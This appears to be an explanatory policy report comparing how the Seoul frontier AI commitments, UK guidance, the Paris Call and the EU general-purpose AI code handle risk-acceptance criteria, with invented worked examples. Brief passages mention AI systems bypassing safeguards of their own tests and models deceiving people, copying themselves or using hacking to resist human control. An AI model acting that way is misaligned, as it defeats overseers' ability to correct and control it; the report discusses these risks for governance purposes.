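# Risk-acceptance criteria in the Seoul frontier AI commitments and the EU general-purpose AI code

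## What it means to state an acceptable level of risk

A risk-acceptance criterion is a rule, fixed in advance, for deciding whether a risk is acceptable. Regulators of nuclear power, aviation and shipping have used such rules, many of them numerical, for decades. The idea is recent in AI. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set out thresholds at which the severe risks of their models would be intolerable. In July 2025 the European Union published a code of practice for general-purpose AI, meaning models that can perform a wide range of tasks. Companies that sign it commit to setting criteria for accepting large-scale risks, and to going ahead only when a model meets them. Developers usually put such criteria in a frontier safety framework, a published policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from their most capable models.

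A policy of this kind can describe dangerous capabilities and safeguards at length without stating how much risk the company will accept, but the company still accepts some. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a developer whose model raises by 0.01% the risk that a malicious actor acquires a biological weapon. By releasing the model, the developer accepts that increase, even if nobody at the company calculated it. Whether developers have stated how much risk they accept, or have only named the capabilities that worry them and the precautions they take, depends on what counts as stating it.

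### Likelihood joined to severity

Koessler and colleagues define risk as the combination of a harm's likelihood and severity. Article 3 of the EU's AI Act defines it the same way.

A level of risk must include both a severity and a probability. A company that promises to keep the chance of misuse below 1% a year has not stated a level of risk, because the misuse might be a forged school essay or a poisoned reservoir. In AI, it is more common to omit the probability. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's framework as saying that a new biological threat as grave as the most dangerous known agents, which models could help people create, "could cause millions of deaths". This gives a severity but no probability, so a reader cannot tell whether OpenAI would accept a one-in-a-thousand chance of the event or reject even one in a billion. The framework scored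 0% on the paper's test, which required numbers for the severity and probability of every risk.

Koessler and colleagues allow an acceptable level of risk to be stated as a range (a 1–5% chance, 10,000 to 100,000 deaths) or in words, such as a rule to proceed only if the risk is low. They found that regulators hardly ever use limits stated in words. Such limits are loose, since two honest assessors can disagree about whether a model has exceeded them.

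A limit also needs a time period and a defined scope. A developer that counts only harm within 12 months would leave out a weapons project that takes several years. The number of scenarios covered by one limit also matters. American regulators used to allow a risk of 30 in a million for each of three dangers of a rocket launch (debris, toxic release and blast). They later replaced the three limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all the dangers together, which allows about the same total risk because the old limits added up to 90 in a million.

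British nuclear regulation provides an example of a complete limit. Target 9 in *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2014), the handbook for inspectors at the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), covers accidents at a site that kill 100 or more people, either immediately or years later. The total chance of such accidents should not exceed 1 in 100,000 a year, and the objective is 1 in 10 million. If the risk is between the two figures, the operator must keep reducing it until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. If the risk is above the upper figure, the operator must show that no reasonably practicable improvement is available in the short term. Inspectors should then look for a plan to reduce the risk quickly and consider shutting the plant.

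ONR treats Target 9 as a guide to judgement rather than an automatic trigger, and the target has no legal force of its own. ONR warns inspectors against being drawn into arguments over small refinements that would bring an estimate just under the target figure, because these do not make the plant safer. ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a consultation draft, keeps both figures but renames them risk indicators. ONR (2026) planned to publish the final text by the end of the year, and to update the risk framework once a government panel has reported on how much nuclear risk is tolerable.

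### Four kinds of criterion

A limit like Target 9 is one form of risk-acceptance criterion. AI developers use four forms in their documents, sometimes several in the same paragraph. The examples in the table are invented.

| Kind of criterion | What it fixes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stated risk level (risk threshold) | A likelihood joined to a severity of harm | The model may add at most a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of an attack that kills over 1,000 people. |
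| Capability threshold | Something a model can do that triggers further safeguards or a halt | If the model can guide a novice through making a known pathogen, we add safeguards before release. |
| Safeguard requirement | A protective measure, or a standard of performance for one | Before release, our filters must stop 99% of requests for help with weapons. |
| Marginal-risk test | The risk a model adds to a chosen baseline | We release the model if it gives an attacker little that a search engine does not. |

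*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) found that developers most often express their criteria as capability thresholds, using capability as a proxy for risk. The proxy is reasonable, since a model that cannot help with a pathogen adds little to the danger from pathogens. But the danger also depends on how many people want to make a pathogen, how competent they are, whether they can access the model, and how well prepared everyone else is. Koessler and colleagues observed in 2024 that developers mostly asked whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm, and much less how likely it was to do so. Thresholds set this way can be too strict as well as too lax. The terminology is also confusing, since OpenAI's 2023 framework used "risk thresholds" for what are capability thresholds by the definitions used here.

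Safeguard requirements resemble older rules in other industries, under which a regulator may accept a risk if the operator uses the best available technology. Such a rule can be strict and easy to check, but it does not specify how much risk remains once the technology is in place.

Marginal-risk tests need more care because their results depend on the baseline. Ziosi and colleagues found developers comparing their models with human performance, earlier states of the world, their own previous model and competitors' models. If each company measures against the latest model on the market, every increase can look small while the total risk grows, and no company will detect that growth from its own test. Koessler and colleagues argue that the increase has to be absolute, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. A company that specifies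 an absolute increase in the probability of a particular harm has set both a marginal-risk test and a risk level, as in the top row of the table, whereas "little more than a search engine" gives only a comparison.

The table excludes compute thresholds, which appear in the same discussions, because they do not set an acceptable level of risk. They refer to the amount of computation used to train a model. The AI Act classifies general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations as posing systemic risk, roughly a large-scale risk specific to the most advanced models, and their providers take on extra duties. Koessler and colleagues treat such a threshold as an initial filter that identifies which models need a closer look. Developers can measure training compute easily and early, but it is an even less direct indicator of harm than capability is. A model above the threshold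 may still turn out to be fit for release.

### Using a risk threshold directly or indirectly

Suppose a company does fix a risk threshold. Koessler and colleagues describe two ways of using it.

Other industries mostly apply their risk limits directly. A company estimates the risk of what it is about to do and compares the estimate with the limit. If the estimate is too high, the company adds safety measures and estimates again. Exceeding the limit could rule out the activity, or it could only require the company to run more tests or to notify its board or a regulator, who might hold a veto.

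A company can use a risk threshold indirectly, to set capability thresholds. It first builds a risk model, which maps the routes from a model's capabilities to actual harm. It then works out the level of capability at which the risk would exceed the risk threshold, and which safeguards would bring it back under. That level becomes the capability threshold, and reaching it triggers the safeguards. When a new model arrives, staff test its capabilities and need not estimate the risk afresh. American nuclear regulators do something similar when they use general safety goals to decide which requirements to impose on plants.

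For now, the paper recommends basing decisions mainly on capability thresholds, which risk thresholds should inform but not dictate, because estimates of AI risk are still highly unreliable and tests of capability are much less so. A company might learn from its own estimates that a capability threshold is too lax and keep it anyway, because the capability is very useful or because it distrusts the estimates. An outsider who sees only the capability threshold cannot tell that this happened.

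### An invented example

Every figure here is made up, and serves only to show how the pieces connect.

A hypothetical developer decides that its model may add at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an attack that kills more than 1,000 people. This limit is ten times ONR's upper figure, which applies to an event with a tenth of the deaths. The developer believes that 50 groups a year attempt such an attack. Each attempt has a 0.01% chance of success without the model and a 0.1% chance with the model's unrestricted help.

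The sum is short:

- Without the model: 50 × 0.01% = 0.5% a year.
- With the model: 50 × 0.1% = 5% a year.
- Added by the model: 4.5% a year.

Multiplying like this slightly overstates the chance of at least one success. The exact increase is 4.4%, not 4.5%, but the difference doesn't matter here. The limit is 0.01% a year, so the safeguards have to cut the added risk about 450-fold (4.5% ÷ 0.01%).

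The baseline risk of 0.5% is already 50 times the limit. Applying that limit to total risk would rule out every model, even one that adds no risk, so the developer applied it to the increase in risk instead.

The division gives the standard that the safeguards must meet. If an attacker gets either the model's full help or none, the safeguards can let through at most one attempt in 450, so they have to stop about 99.8% of attempts. If they stopped 99% in testing, the model would still add 0.045% a year, four and a half times the limit, and a developer that used its limit directly would not release the model yet.

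The capability threshold comes from the same 0.01% limit, which allows an extra 0.0002 percentage points per attempt when spread over 50 attempts. Any model whose unrestricted help would raise an attacker's chance from 0.01% to more than 0.0102% therefore needs safeguards. No laboratory test can measure that difference, so the developer has to use considerable judgement to translate it into something testable, perhaps the number of steps in making a pathogen that a novice can complete with the model's help.

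If the developer publishes only the safeguard standard of stopping 99.8% of attackers, without the limit, readers can't tell how much risk it is accepting. Under that standard, the yearly chance of catastrophe is 1 in 100,000 with 5 attempts a year, 1 in 10,000 with 50, and 1 in 1,000 with 500. Publishing only the capability threshold has the same problem, because the yearly risk from an extra 0.0002 points per attempt also depends on the number of attempts. In both cases, readers also wouldn't learn that the developer had 1,000 deaths in mind rather than 10 or a million.

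### What to ask of a document

To find out whether a company has stated how much risk it accepts, a reader needs answers to five questions.

1. Is there a likelihood? A probability counts, and so does a graded word such as "low" if the company applies it to the chance of harm. "Could" does not.
2. Is there a severity? It might be a number of deaths, a sum of money, or a class of event that the company has defined.
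3. Does the limit apply to the risk before or after safeguards? Risk managers distinguish inherent risk, before any safeguards, from residual risk, which is what remains once they are in place. In the invented example the model adds 4.5% a year before safeguards and has to add no more than 0.01% after them. Target 9 concerns residual risk.
4. Who judges? In British nuclear regulation the operator makes the estimate and ONR's inspectors, who work for neither the operator nor its shareholders, decide whether to believe it. An AI developer may do both jobs itself.
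5. What happens when a model passes the limit? The company might halt, add safeguards and test again, tell its board, or revise the limit.

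## The Seoul commitments of May 2024: the promise to define intolerable risk

On 21 May 2024, the first day of the AI Seoul Summit, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to a set of Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, lists them: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to define in it the point at which severe risks from its models would become intolerable. A sentence near the end of the commitments let the companies choose how to measure that point, so they did not have to express it as an amount of risk.

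### The British guidance of 2023

Most of these ideas had already appeared in British guidance. In September 2023 the UK's technology secretary asked leading developers to publish their safety policies, and they did so on 27 October, the week before the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, according to the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. The same day, the government published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a guide to what such policies might contain. It described the guide as a "potential menu" and stressed that companies did not have to adopt any of it.

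One option was for companies to set "risk thresholds" in advance "that limit the level of risk accepted". The detailed advice under this option is mostly about capabilities, although the wording suggests a stated risk level. Officials told companies to link the thresholds to dangerous capabilities, for example by aiming not to deploy a system that "significantly increases the risk of cyberattacks or fraud". The example gives no severity, and "significantly" is the only indication of likelihood.

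The guidance also covered the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. Officials suggested that companies could apply risk acceptance criteria to this remaining risk, in numbers or in words, "as is standard in many other contexts". For example, a company could accept a risk only after reducing it to a level "as low as reasonably practicable". British inspectors expect roughly the same of a nuclear operator whose accident risk lies between the two figures of Target 9.

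The Seoul text is firmer than the guidance on stopping. Officials had advised companies to prepare to pause, whereas at Seoul the companies promised to stop if they could not control the risk. The text is looser on thresholds and notification. The guidance called for thresholds so specific that several observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had reached one. It also advised companies to notify the government when that happened, and again before deployment. The Seoul text contains neither provision and does not use the phrase "risk acceptance criteria".

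### What the companies promised, clause by clause

The full text, archived in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has eight numbered clauses. In clause I the companies agree to assess the risks of a model before deploying it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. The next three clauses set out the promise about thresholds.

Under clause II, companies will set out thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". They will check whether a model has crossed a threshold and monitor how close it is to doing so. The wording then changes from "will" to "should". Companies should set the thresholds with input from trusted actors, including their home governments "as appropriate", and the thresholds should be consistent with international agreements those governments have joined. Companies should also explain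 how they decided on the thresholds and give specific examples of when a model would pose intolerable risk.

The clause does not specify who deems a risk intolerable. In practice it has to be the company, which also decides whether mitigation is adequate. A company's home government is that of the country where it has its headquarters, so the text suggests that OpenAI consult the US government and Zhipu consult the Chinese government. Other governments have no named role, though an engineered pathogen released in one country could also kill people in others.

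Clause III commits companies to describing how they will choose and apply safeguards to keep risks within the thresholds. These safeguards include security for unreleased model weights, the files of learned parameters, which a thief could use to run the model.

Clause IV commits each company to set out what it will do if a model's risk meets or exceeds a threshold. The company will develop or deploy the model further only if it assesses that residual risk would stay below the threshold. "In the extreme", if no safeguards can achieve this, it will not develop or deploy the model at all. The commitment covers development as well as release, so a company can't meet it just by keeping a dangerous model in-house.

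Clause II uses the threshold to mark the point where risk would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and clause IV uses the same threshold as a ceiling on the risk that remains with safeguards in place. A threshold that combines a likelihood with a severity can serve both purposes. For example, the hypothetical developer from the previous section has a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year. If a model would exceed that limit without safeguards, it needs them, and the company can go ahead once its estimate with safeguards falls below the limit.

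A capability threshold fits clause IV badly. If a model can design a pathogen before the company adds a filter, it can usually still do so afterwards, so it remains past the threshold. The filter only keeps most people from using the ability. "Below" makes sense only if the capability stands for an amount of risk, namely the risk that an unprotected model would pose if it had just reached the threshold. A company that derived its capability threshold from a risk threshold knows that amount. Without that figure, a company cannot compare the residual risk with anything and can only ask whether its safeguards seem good enough.

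### Four ways to define a threshold

Under the definitions that follow the clauses, companies can set thresholds using "model capabilities, estimates of risk, implemented safeguards, deployment contexts", a combination of these, or "other relevant risk factors". The only condition is that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached the thresholds. Koessler and colleagues equate "estimates of risk" with what they call risk thresholds, so a company that uses one of the other measures can comply without stating a risk level.

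The examples below are invented. All four concern cyberattacks, to make the differences easier to see.

| Measure | Example of a breach | How the company checks | How it gets back below the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model capabilities | The model can break into a well-defended corporate network unaided. | It tests the model. | Safeguards leave the capability in place, so it has to specify which safeguards are enough. |
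| Estimates of risk | The model adds more than a 1% yearly chance of an attack costing over $1 billion. | It estimates likelihood and damage. | It adds safeguards until the estimate is 1% or less. |
| Implemented safeguards | Hired testers get past the misuse filters in under 40 hours. | It hires testers. | It improves the filters until they hold for 40 hours. |
| Deployment context | Anyone can download a model that has advanced hacking skills. | It looks at who has access. | It restricts access. |

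Only the estimate of risk shows how much harm the company will tolerate and how likely that harm may be. But it is also the hardest to reconcile with the condition about breaches. One team might put the yearly chance at 0.3% and another at 3%, and they would then disagree about whether the model had breached the limit. Because anyone can rerun a hacking test, a company could reasonably have cited the text of the commitments to justify choosing capability thresholds instead.

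A threshold based on safeguards makes little sense alone, because weak filters on a harmless model aren't intolerable. The company also has to specify which models need the filters, usually by naming a capability. A threshold based on deployment context is also incomplete. Restricting access deals with the danger from the public, but thieves could still steal a model that the company uses only internally, and the British guidance had warned in 2023 that merely possessing some models may be dangerous. To cover clause IV's promise about development, a company would need a second threshold for models it never releases.

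In practice, companies mostly defined their thresholds by capabilities. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, compares twelve published frameworks and lists capability thresholds first among their shared components.

### Whether a framework without a risk level keeps the promise

A framework that uses capability thresholds and gives no probability or number of deaths can satisfy the letter of the commitments. The text expressly permits such thresholds and does not require a company to publish either figure. The framework could still fall short in other ways, for instance by omitting the examples of intolerable situations or the procedure for a model whose safeguards prove inadequate.

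The purpose is harder to settle, because the people who welcomed the commitments wanted different things from them. Michelle Donelan, then the technology secretary, spoke of "thresholds of risk beyond which they won't release their models" in the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. In the previous day's press release, Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, called them "red lines". A capability threshold can work as a red line if the company names the safeguards that go with it and intends to keep its promise to stop. The company has then committed itself in advance, and outsiders have some chance of noticing if it breaks that commitment.

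The UK government quoted Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, as expecting the commitments to help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough for safety. Capability thresholds are not sufficient for that judgment, because two companies could publish identical thresholds and safeguards while knowingly accepting very different levels of risk.

Companies never promised to publish risk levels, so it would be unfair to accuse them of breaking a promise if they don't. The commitments list this as an option but do not require it. Even Koessler and colleagues would base decisions mainly on capabilities for now, though they wrote in 2024 that it was unclear whether the capability thresholds companies had adopted kept risk to an acceptable level.

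Clause II offers a way to find out, because companies should explain how they decided on their thresholds. An honest explanation of why a threshold is set at one capability rather than a slightly weaker one has to include some view of the risk above and below it, even if only that the risk below is low. A framework that lists capabilities without this explanation does not serve the purpose of the commitments, and arguably does not fully comply with their text.

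### Nobody to enforce it

The commitments are voluntary, with no penalty for breaking them and nobody appointed to check compliance. Each company relies on its own internal governance to follow them (clause VI). Companies promise to tell the public how they are carrying out the commitments, unless doing so would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society (clause VII). They also promise to explain "how, if at all" outsiders take part in assessing their risks (clause VIII), so a company could comply by saying that none do.

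The introduction to the commitments also lets companies change their approach, because the science is still developing, provided they publish the change and their reasons. That is sensible for a young field, but it means a company whose next model is about to cross a threshold can move the threshold, give its reasons and still comply. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models but said other regulatory measures would "obviously" have to accompany a voluntary commitment.

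Signatories faced no penalty for missing the deadline either. In early 2025 METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* page still listed six signatories that had published no framework, two of which had only just joined. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the official page for the text, records that officials added more organisations on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, identified them as Nvidia, the American start-up Magic, and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI, which brought the total to 20. The commitments contain no separate deadline for latecomers.

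### The governments' own promise

Governments made a parallel promise on the second day at Seoul. In the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the EU planned to work with companies, academics and civil society to identify thresholds for severe risk, with "the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the Paris summit. The United States signed. MLex (2024) reported that China attended the session but did not join the agreement. The Chinese company Zhipu, however, had signed the companies' version the day before.

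The British press release put this more strongly, announcing that countries had agreed to develop "shared risk thresholds". In the statement itself, ministers planned to identify thresholds and draw up proposals, but did not commit to adopting any. They also sought a different kind of threshold from the companies', the level at which risk would be "severe absent appropriate mitigations". This level determines when a developer needs safeguards, but not how much risk may remain once they are in place. Donelan made the same distinction when she described company thresholds as limits on release and the countries' thresholds as the point "where risks become severe".

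The ministers gave only two examples of severe risk: a model able to "meaningfully assist" non-state actors in making or using chemical or biological weapons, and a model able or inclined to evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. Both examples describe what a model can or tends to do, without specifying a likelihood, so governments had begun to take the same approach as the companies.

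Agreed thresholds would have mattered to the companies because, under clause II, their own thresholds should align with relevant international agreements. They would also have answered the objection that companies should not decide how much danger the public bears when they profit from the decision. Koessler and colleagues argue that regulators are ultimately the most legitimate actors to define risk thresholds.

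### From Paris in 2025 to the Paris Call of 2026

Neither the Paris summit in February 2025 nor the next one, in New Delhi in February 2026, produced common thresholds. The Paris closing statement, which Britain and the United States declined to sign, noted the voluntary commitments made at the earlier summits but added nothing about intolerable risk.

Governments returned to the subject that autumn, after several AI systems had bypassed the safeguards of their own tests. The President of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published on 21 September, cites such cases as a reason to act. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission backed the call, which asked for mandatory testing and raised the possibility of an international oversight body.

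Seven weeks later, on 9 November 2026, President Macron hosted a meeting that agreed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The full text, in the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), lists the companies' Seoul commitments, but not the ministers' statement, among the efforts it builds on. Its signatories commit to establishing "a common framework for the evaluation and risk management of frontier models". They agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format, which would make models easier to compare. The text sets no common limit on risk and contains nothing like each company's promise at Seoul to set its own. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reported that the French safety group CeSIA thought the declaration was too weak.

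The Paris Call goes further than the Seoul commitments on some points. Developers commit to building fail-safe mechanisms that can shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use. At Seoul they had promised to stop if they could not keep risk below their thresholds, but they had not committed to building any means of doing so. The Paris text does not, however, set a level of risk at which a developer has to use these mechanisms. Signatories also promise to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities establish or recognise, and accept oversight by those authorities. They have nothing to comply with where a country has no standards, but if a country adopted a risk limit as one of its standards, the promise would cover it.

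Fewer of the important parties signed the Paris call than had signed in Seoul. Six states and ten companies signed on the first day, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), and the declaration remained open to others. The Dutch government's list from the next day adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, making nine states, and omits the Japanese developer Sakana AI, leaving nine companies. Only five of the 20 Seoul companies are on that list: Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Of the 27 countries whose ministers had planned to identify thresholds together, five signed. South Korea, the host in 2024, did not sign, nor did the United States, China, Google or Meta.

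## The EU code of practice: what its rules on accepting systemic risk require

The Seoul commitments were not based on any law. The EU's code of practice is also voluntary, but it details legal duties that bind a company whether or not it signs. A signatory must estimate the likelihood and severity of the harm its model might cause, and may proceed only if it judges the risk acceptable. The code sets no numerical limit on acceptable risk. Each company writes its own criteria, and for the risks the drafters singled out, those criteria must be defined in terms of the model's capabilities.

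### The law behind the code

The AI Act places its heaviest duties for general-purpose AI on providers of models with systemic risk. Article 3 defines this as a risk that is specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models, can spread at scale, and has a significant impact on the EU market, through the models' reach or through foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Article 55 requires these providers to evaluate their models under standardised protocols, as MediaLaws' *AI Code of Practice 2nd draft analysis* explains, and to assess and mitigate the systemic risks. It does not specify how far they must reduce a risk. Under Article 56, the code provides the practical rules for meeting these duties, according to CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*.

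A provider that signs the code can use it to show that it is meeting Article 55. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, then checks whether the provider follows the code. Following the code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance, so the AI Office could still find that a signatory had broken the law. A provider that does not sign has the same legal duties and must show another way of meeting them.

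The Commission appointed nine independent experts to write the chapter on safety and security, which contains the rules on accepting risk. In *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), Samwald, Bengio and colleagues divided the chapter into ten commitments, each made up of numbered measures. Their statement on publication, included in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, shows that they assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would fall under the chapter.

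### From a list of risks to an estimate

Suppose that an invented company, Alder, has trained a model and wants to release it in the EU. It begins by listing the systemic risks (Measure 2.1). Four of them go on the list whatever the model is like:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** the model makes attacks or accidents with such materials easier or worse.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
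- **Cyber offence:** the model enables sophisticated cyberattacks on a large scale.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model helps someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of whole populations or of powerful decision-makers.

Alder also has to look for other systemic risks, starting from broad types such as risks to public health or fundamental rights, and taking account of incidents with similar models. For every risk on its list, it writes scenarios of how the harm could happen. It then tests the model and traces how the model's abilities could lead to the harm.

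Under Measure 3.4, Alder next estimates "the probability and severity of harm". Test results alone are not enough, because the estimate must cover both. Alder can choose the format. Samwald and colleagues give three examples: a score such as "moderate" or "critical", a pair of grades such as "unlikely" for probability and "high" for impact, and a pair of numerical ranges, with probability in per cent and damage in euros.

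The AI Office would learn from the numerical ranges how much harm Alder expects and how often. The pair of grades still separates likelihood from severity, although the code does not define "unlikely" or "high". A single score of "moderate" merges the two, so a reader cannot tell whether Alder expects small harms often or a catastrophe rarely. Suppose Alder's staff estimate, as in the earlier invented example, that without safeguards the model would add 4.5 percentage points a year to the chance of an attack that kills more than 1,000 people. The code allows them to give the AI Office either that figure or only a word for it.

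### Tiers that measure something else

Measure 4.1 then requires Alder to apply the criteria it has already described and justified in its framework. For each of the four specified risks, these criteria must include measurable systemic risk tiers, defined in terms of the model's capabilities. Alder may also include the model's propensities (what it tends to do), risk estimates or other suitable metrics in the definitions. At least one tier must be one that the model has not yet reached.

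Alder's lower tier for biological risk starts where novices using the model can complete 5 of the 10 steps in making a known pathogen, and its upper tier starts at 9. In tests, novices complete 6 steps, so the model has reached only the lower tier. Both thresholds would satisfy the code's rules for defining tiers, and neither includes a probability or a number of deaths.

Alder therefore has to estimate the risk, but its criterion for deciding whether the risk is acceptable need not include the estimate. In the glossary, a tier corresponds to "a certain level of systemic risk", but Alder does not have to state which level corresponds to 5 steps. The measure connects the estimate to the decision only by requiring Alder to "take into account" its risk analysis when it decides.

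CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, describes this stage as comparing risk estimates with predefined acceptance criteria. A company can make that comparison directly only if its criteria are set as levels of risk. If they are set only as capabilities, the company has to use its judgement to relate, for example, a yearly probability to a count of laboratory steps.

Oddly, the rule lets a company use a pure risk limit, such as a maximum yearly chance of a given harm, for a risk outside the four if tiers are unsuitable, but for a biological attack its criteria would also have to include a capability. The preference for capabilities matches the advice of Koessler and colleagues, one of whom, Markus Anderljung, was among the nine drafters. But they also wanted risk thresholds to inform the capability thresholds, which Measure 4.1 makes optional.

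Alder's justification comes closest to a duty to state a risk level. The company has to explain how using its tiers "ensures" that each risk is acceptable. To argue this honestly, it needs some idea of how much risk remains after safeguards and how much would be too much. But it can make the argument without numbers, and the chapter doesn't specify what "acceptable" means. The glossary defines acceptance criteria as the criteria that signatories use to decide whether risks are acceptable, which leaves that decision to the company.

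### The safety margin

Alder has to leave a safety margin between its model's assessed risk and the limit of acceptable risk. The margin covers three things that could make the true risk higher than it looks. The model might become more capable after the assessment, for instance when someone connects it to better tools. The assessment might be wrong, perhaps because testers failed to find everything the model can do. And the safeguards might fail, since attackers can get round them or switch them off.

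Measure 4.1 requires an "appropriate" margin but does not specify its size. A margin is easy to interpret when the limit is numerical. A company that tolerates a risk of 1 in 10,000 and aims for 1 in 20,000 can underestimate the risk by a factor of two without exceeding its limit. Alder could instead apply its margin to the capability, and treat the model as having reached the upper tier once novices complete 8 steps rather than 9. That would leave a margin of one step, but how much that step reduces the risk depends on which step it is and how many people are stuck there.

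### Judging the overall risk

A company must also describe and justify how it decides whether "the overall systemic risk" is acceptable. The glossary does not define this phrase, but in context it appears to mean all the systemic risks of one model taken together.

This requirement is sensible, but capability tiers make it hard to meet. Suppose each of the four specified risks carries a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of catastrophe. If the four are independent, the yearly chance of at least one catastrophe is just under 4 in 10,000. Alder could compare that with a limit for the total, as American regulators do for rocket launches. But capability tiers use measures such as 6 steps towards a pathogen and a 40% score on a hacking test, which nobody can add up because they have no common unit.

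The simplest approach is a rule that the overall risk is acceptable whenever each separate risk is. Such a rule describes a method, but Alder would struggle to justify it, because a model just short of the line on four risks is more dangerous than a model just short of it on one. One risk can also trigger another. Samwald and colleagues list "compounding or cascading" among the features of systemic risk, and a model that had escaped human control could, for example, use its hacking skills to stop people from regaining control. To assess overall risk seriously, a company would need at least a rough common scale of likelihood and severity. The wording on overall risk therefore gives companies a stronger reason to state risk levels than anything in the rules on tiers, although they can still respond in general terms.

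The duty applies to each model separately. If Alder sells five models and finds the risk from each acceptable, Measure 4.1 does not require it to consider their combined risk or the risk added by competitors' models.

### Going ahead, and explaining why

Under Measure 4.2, Alder may develop, release or use the model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. If they are not, or if Alder can foresee that they soon will not be, it must address this before proceeding. It must withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards, and then identify, analyse and judge the risks again. Clause IV of the Seoul commitments contains a similar promise to stop and also leaves the decision to the company, but Measure 4.2 goes further by requiring Alder to act when it can foresee that the risks will soon become unacceptable.

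Alder explains its decision in a Model Report. Under Measure 7.2, the report must give a detailed justification for why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margins, and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. It must also describe how Alder made the decision and whether outsiders influenced it. Measure 7.3 adds the risk estimates and a comparison between the risk with safeguards in place and the risk from a model that testers have pushed to its full ability. The AI Office therefore learns something about residual risk, but if Alder has expressed its estimates in graded words, the office may learn only that the danger went from "likely" to "unlikely".

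The AI Office receives this report but does not approve the release. Alder normally has to submit it unredacted by the time the model goes on the market. A company acting in good faith may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it sends the justification without delay. The company has to update the report when something materially undermines the justification, and usually every six months for its most capable models. Companies have to publish only a summary, and only as far as assessing or mitigating systemic risk makes it necessary. They may leave out sensitive commercial information.

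An appendix also lets companies compare a new model with an older one, which is in effect a marginal-risk test. If the new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, and the company foresees no materially different way for it to cause harm, the company can treat it as "similarly safe or safer" and take on lighter duties. For example, it need not publish a summary of the Model Report. Any model that went on the market before the chapter came out in July 2025 can serve as the reference, provided the company knows the model well and has no reasonable grounds to think its risk unacceptable. No company had judged those older models by the code's procedure.

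### What changed between the drafts

The drafters published three drafts before the final text. In the first, from November 2024, they tied safeguards to "severity tiers", according to Digital Policy Alert's *Published first draft on General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. They had not yet decided which safeguards to assign to each tier. Mondaq's *EU Unveils First Draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) reported that they were inviting comments on which cybersecurity standards to apply at each tier.

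The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) and *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025) developed the provisions on acceptance further. The table compares both drafts with the final text.

| Provision | Second draft | Third draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis of the tiers | Capabilities, harmful scenarios, expected harm or expected use, alone or combined | Capabilities, propensities, outcomes, scenarios, expected harm or numerical risk estimates, alone or combined | Capabilities always; risk estimates and other metrics optional |
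| Risks that need tiers | Every identified risk | At least the selected risks | The four specified risks, and others where tiers are suitable |
| Compulsory tier | One at which risk is unacceptable | One at which risk is unacceptable | One that the model has not reached |
| Common scale for all companies | Where possible | None | None |
| Outside guidance on criteria | AI Office guidance, including on the unacceptable level | Internationally endorsed best practice or AI Office guidance | None in Measure 4.1 |
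| Risk estimates | Numbers or words | Numbers where possible and appropriate | Probability and severity, in numbers or words |
| Safety margin | "Considerable" | "Sufficiently wide", in numbers where possible | "Appropriate" |
| Acceptable risks | Mitigate appropriately | Consider further mitigation | No further duty |
| Overall risk of a model | No separate duty | No separate duty | Company must judge it |

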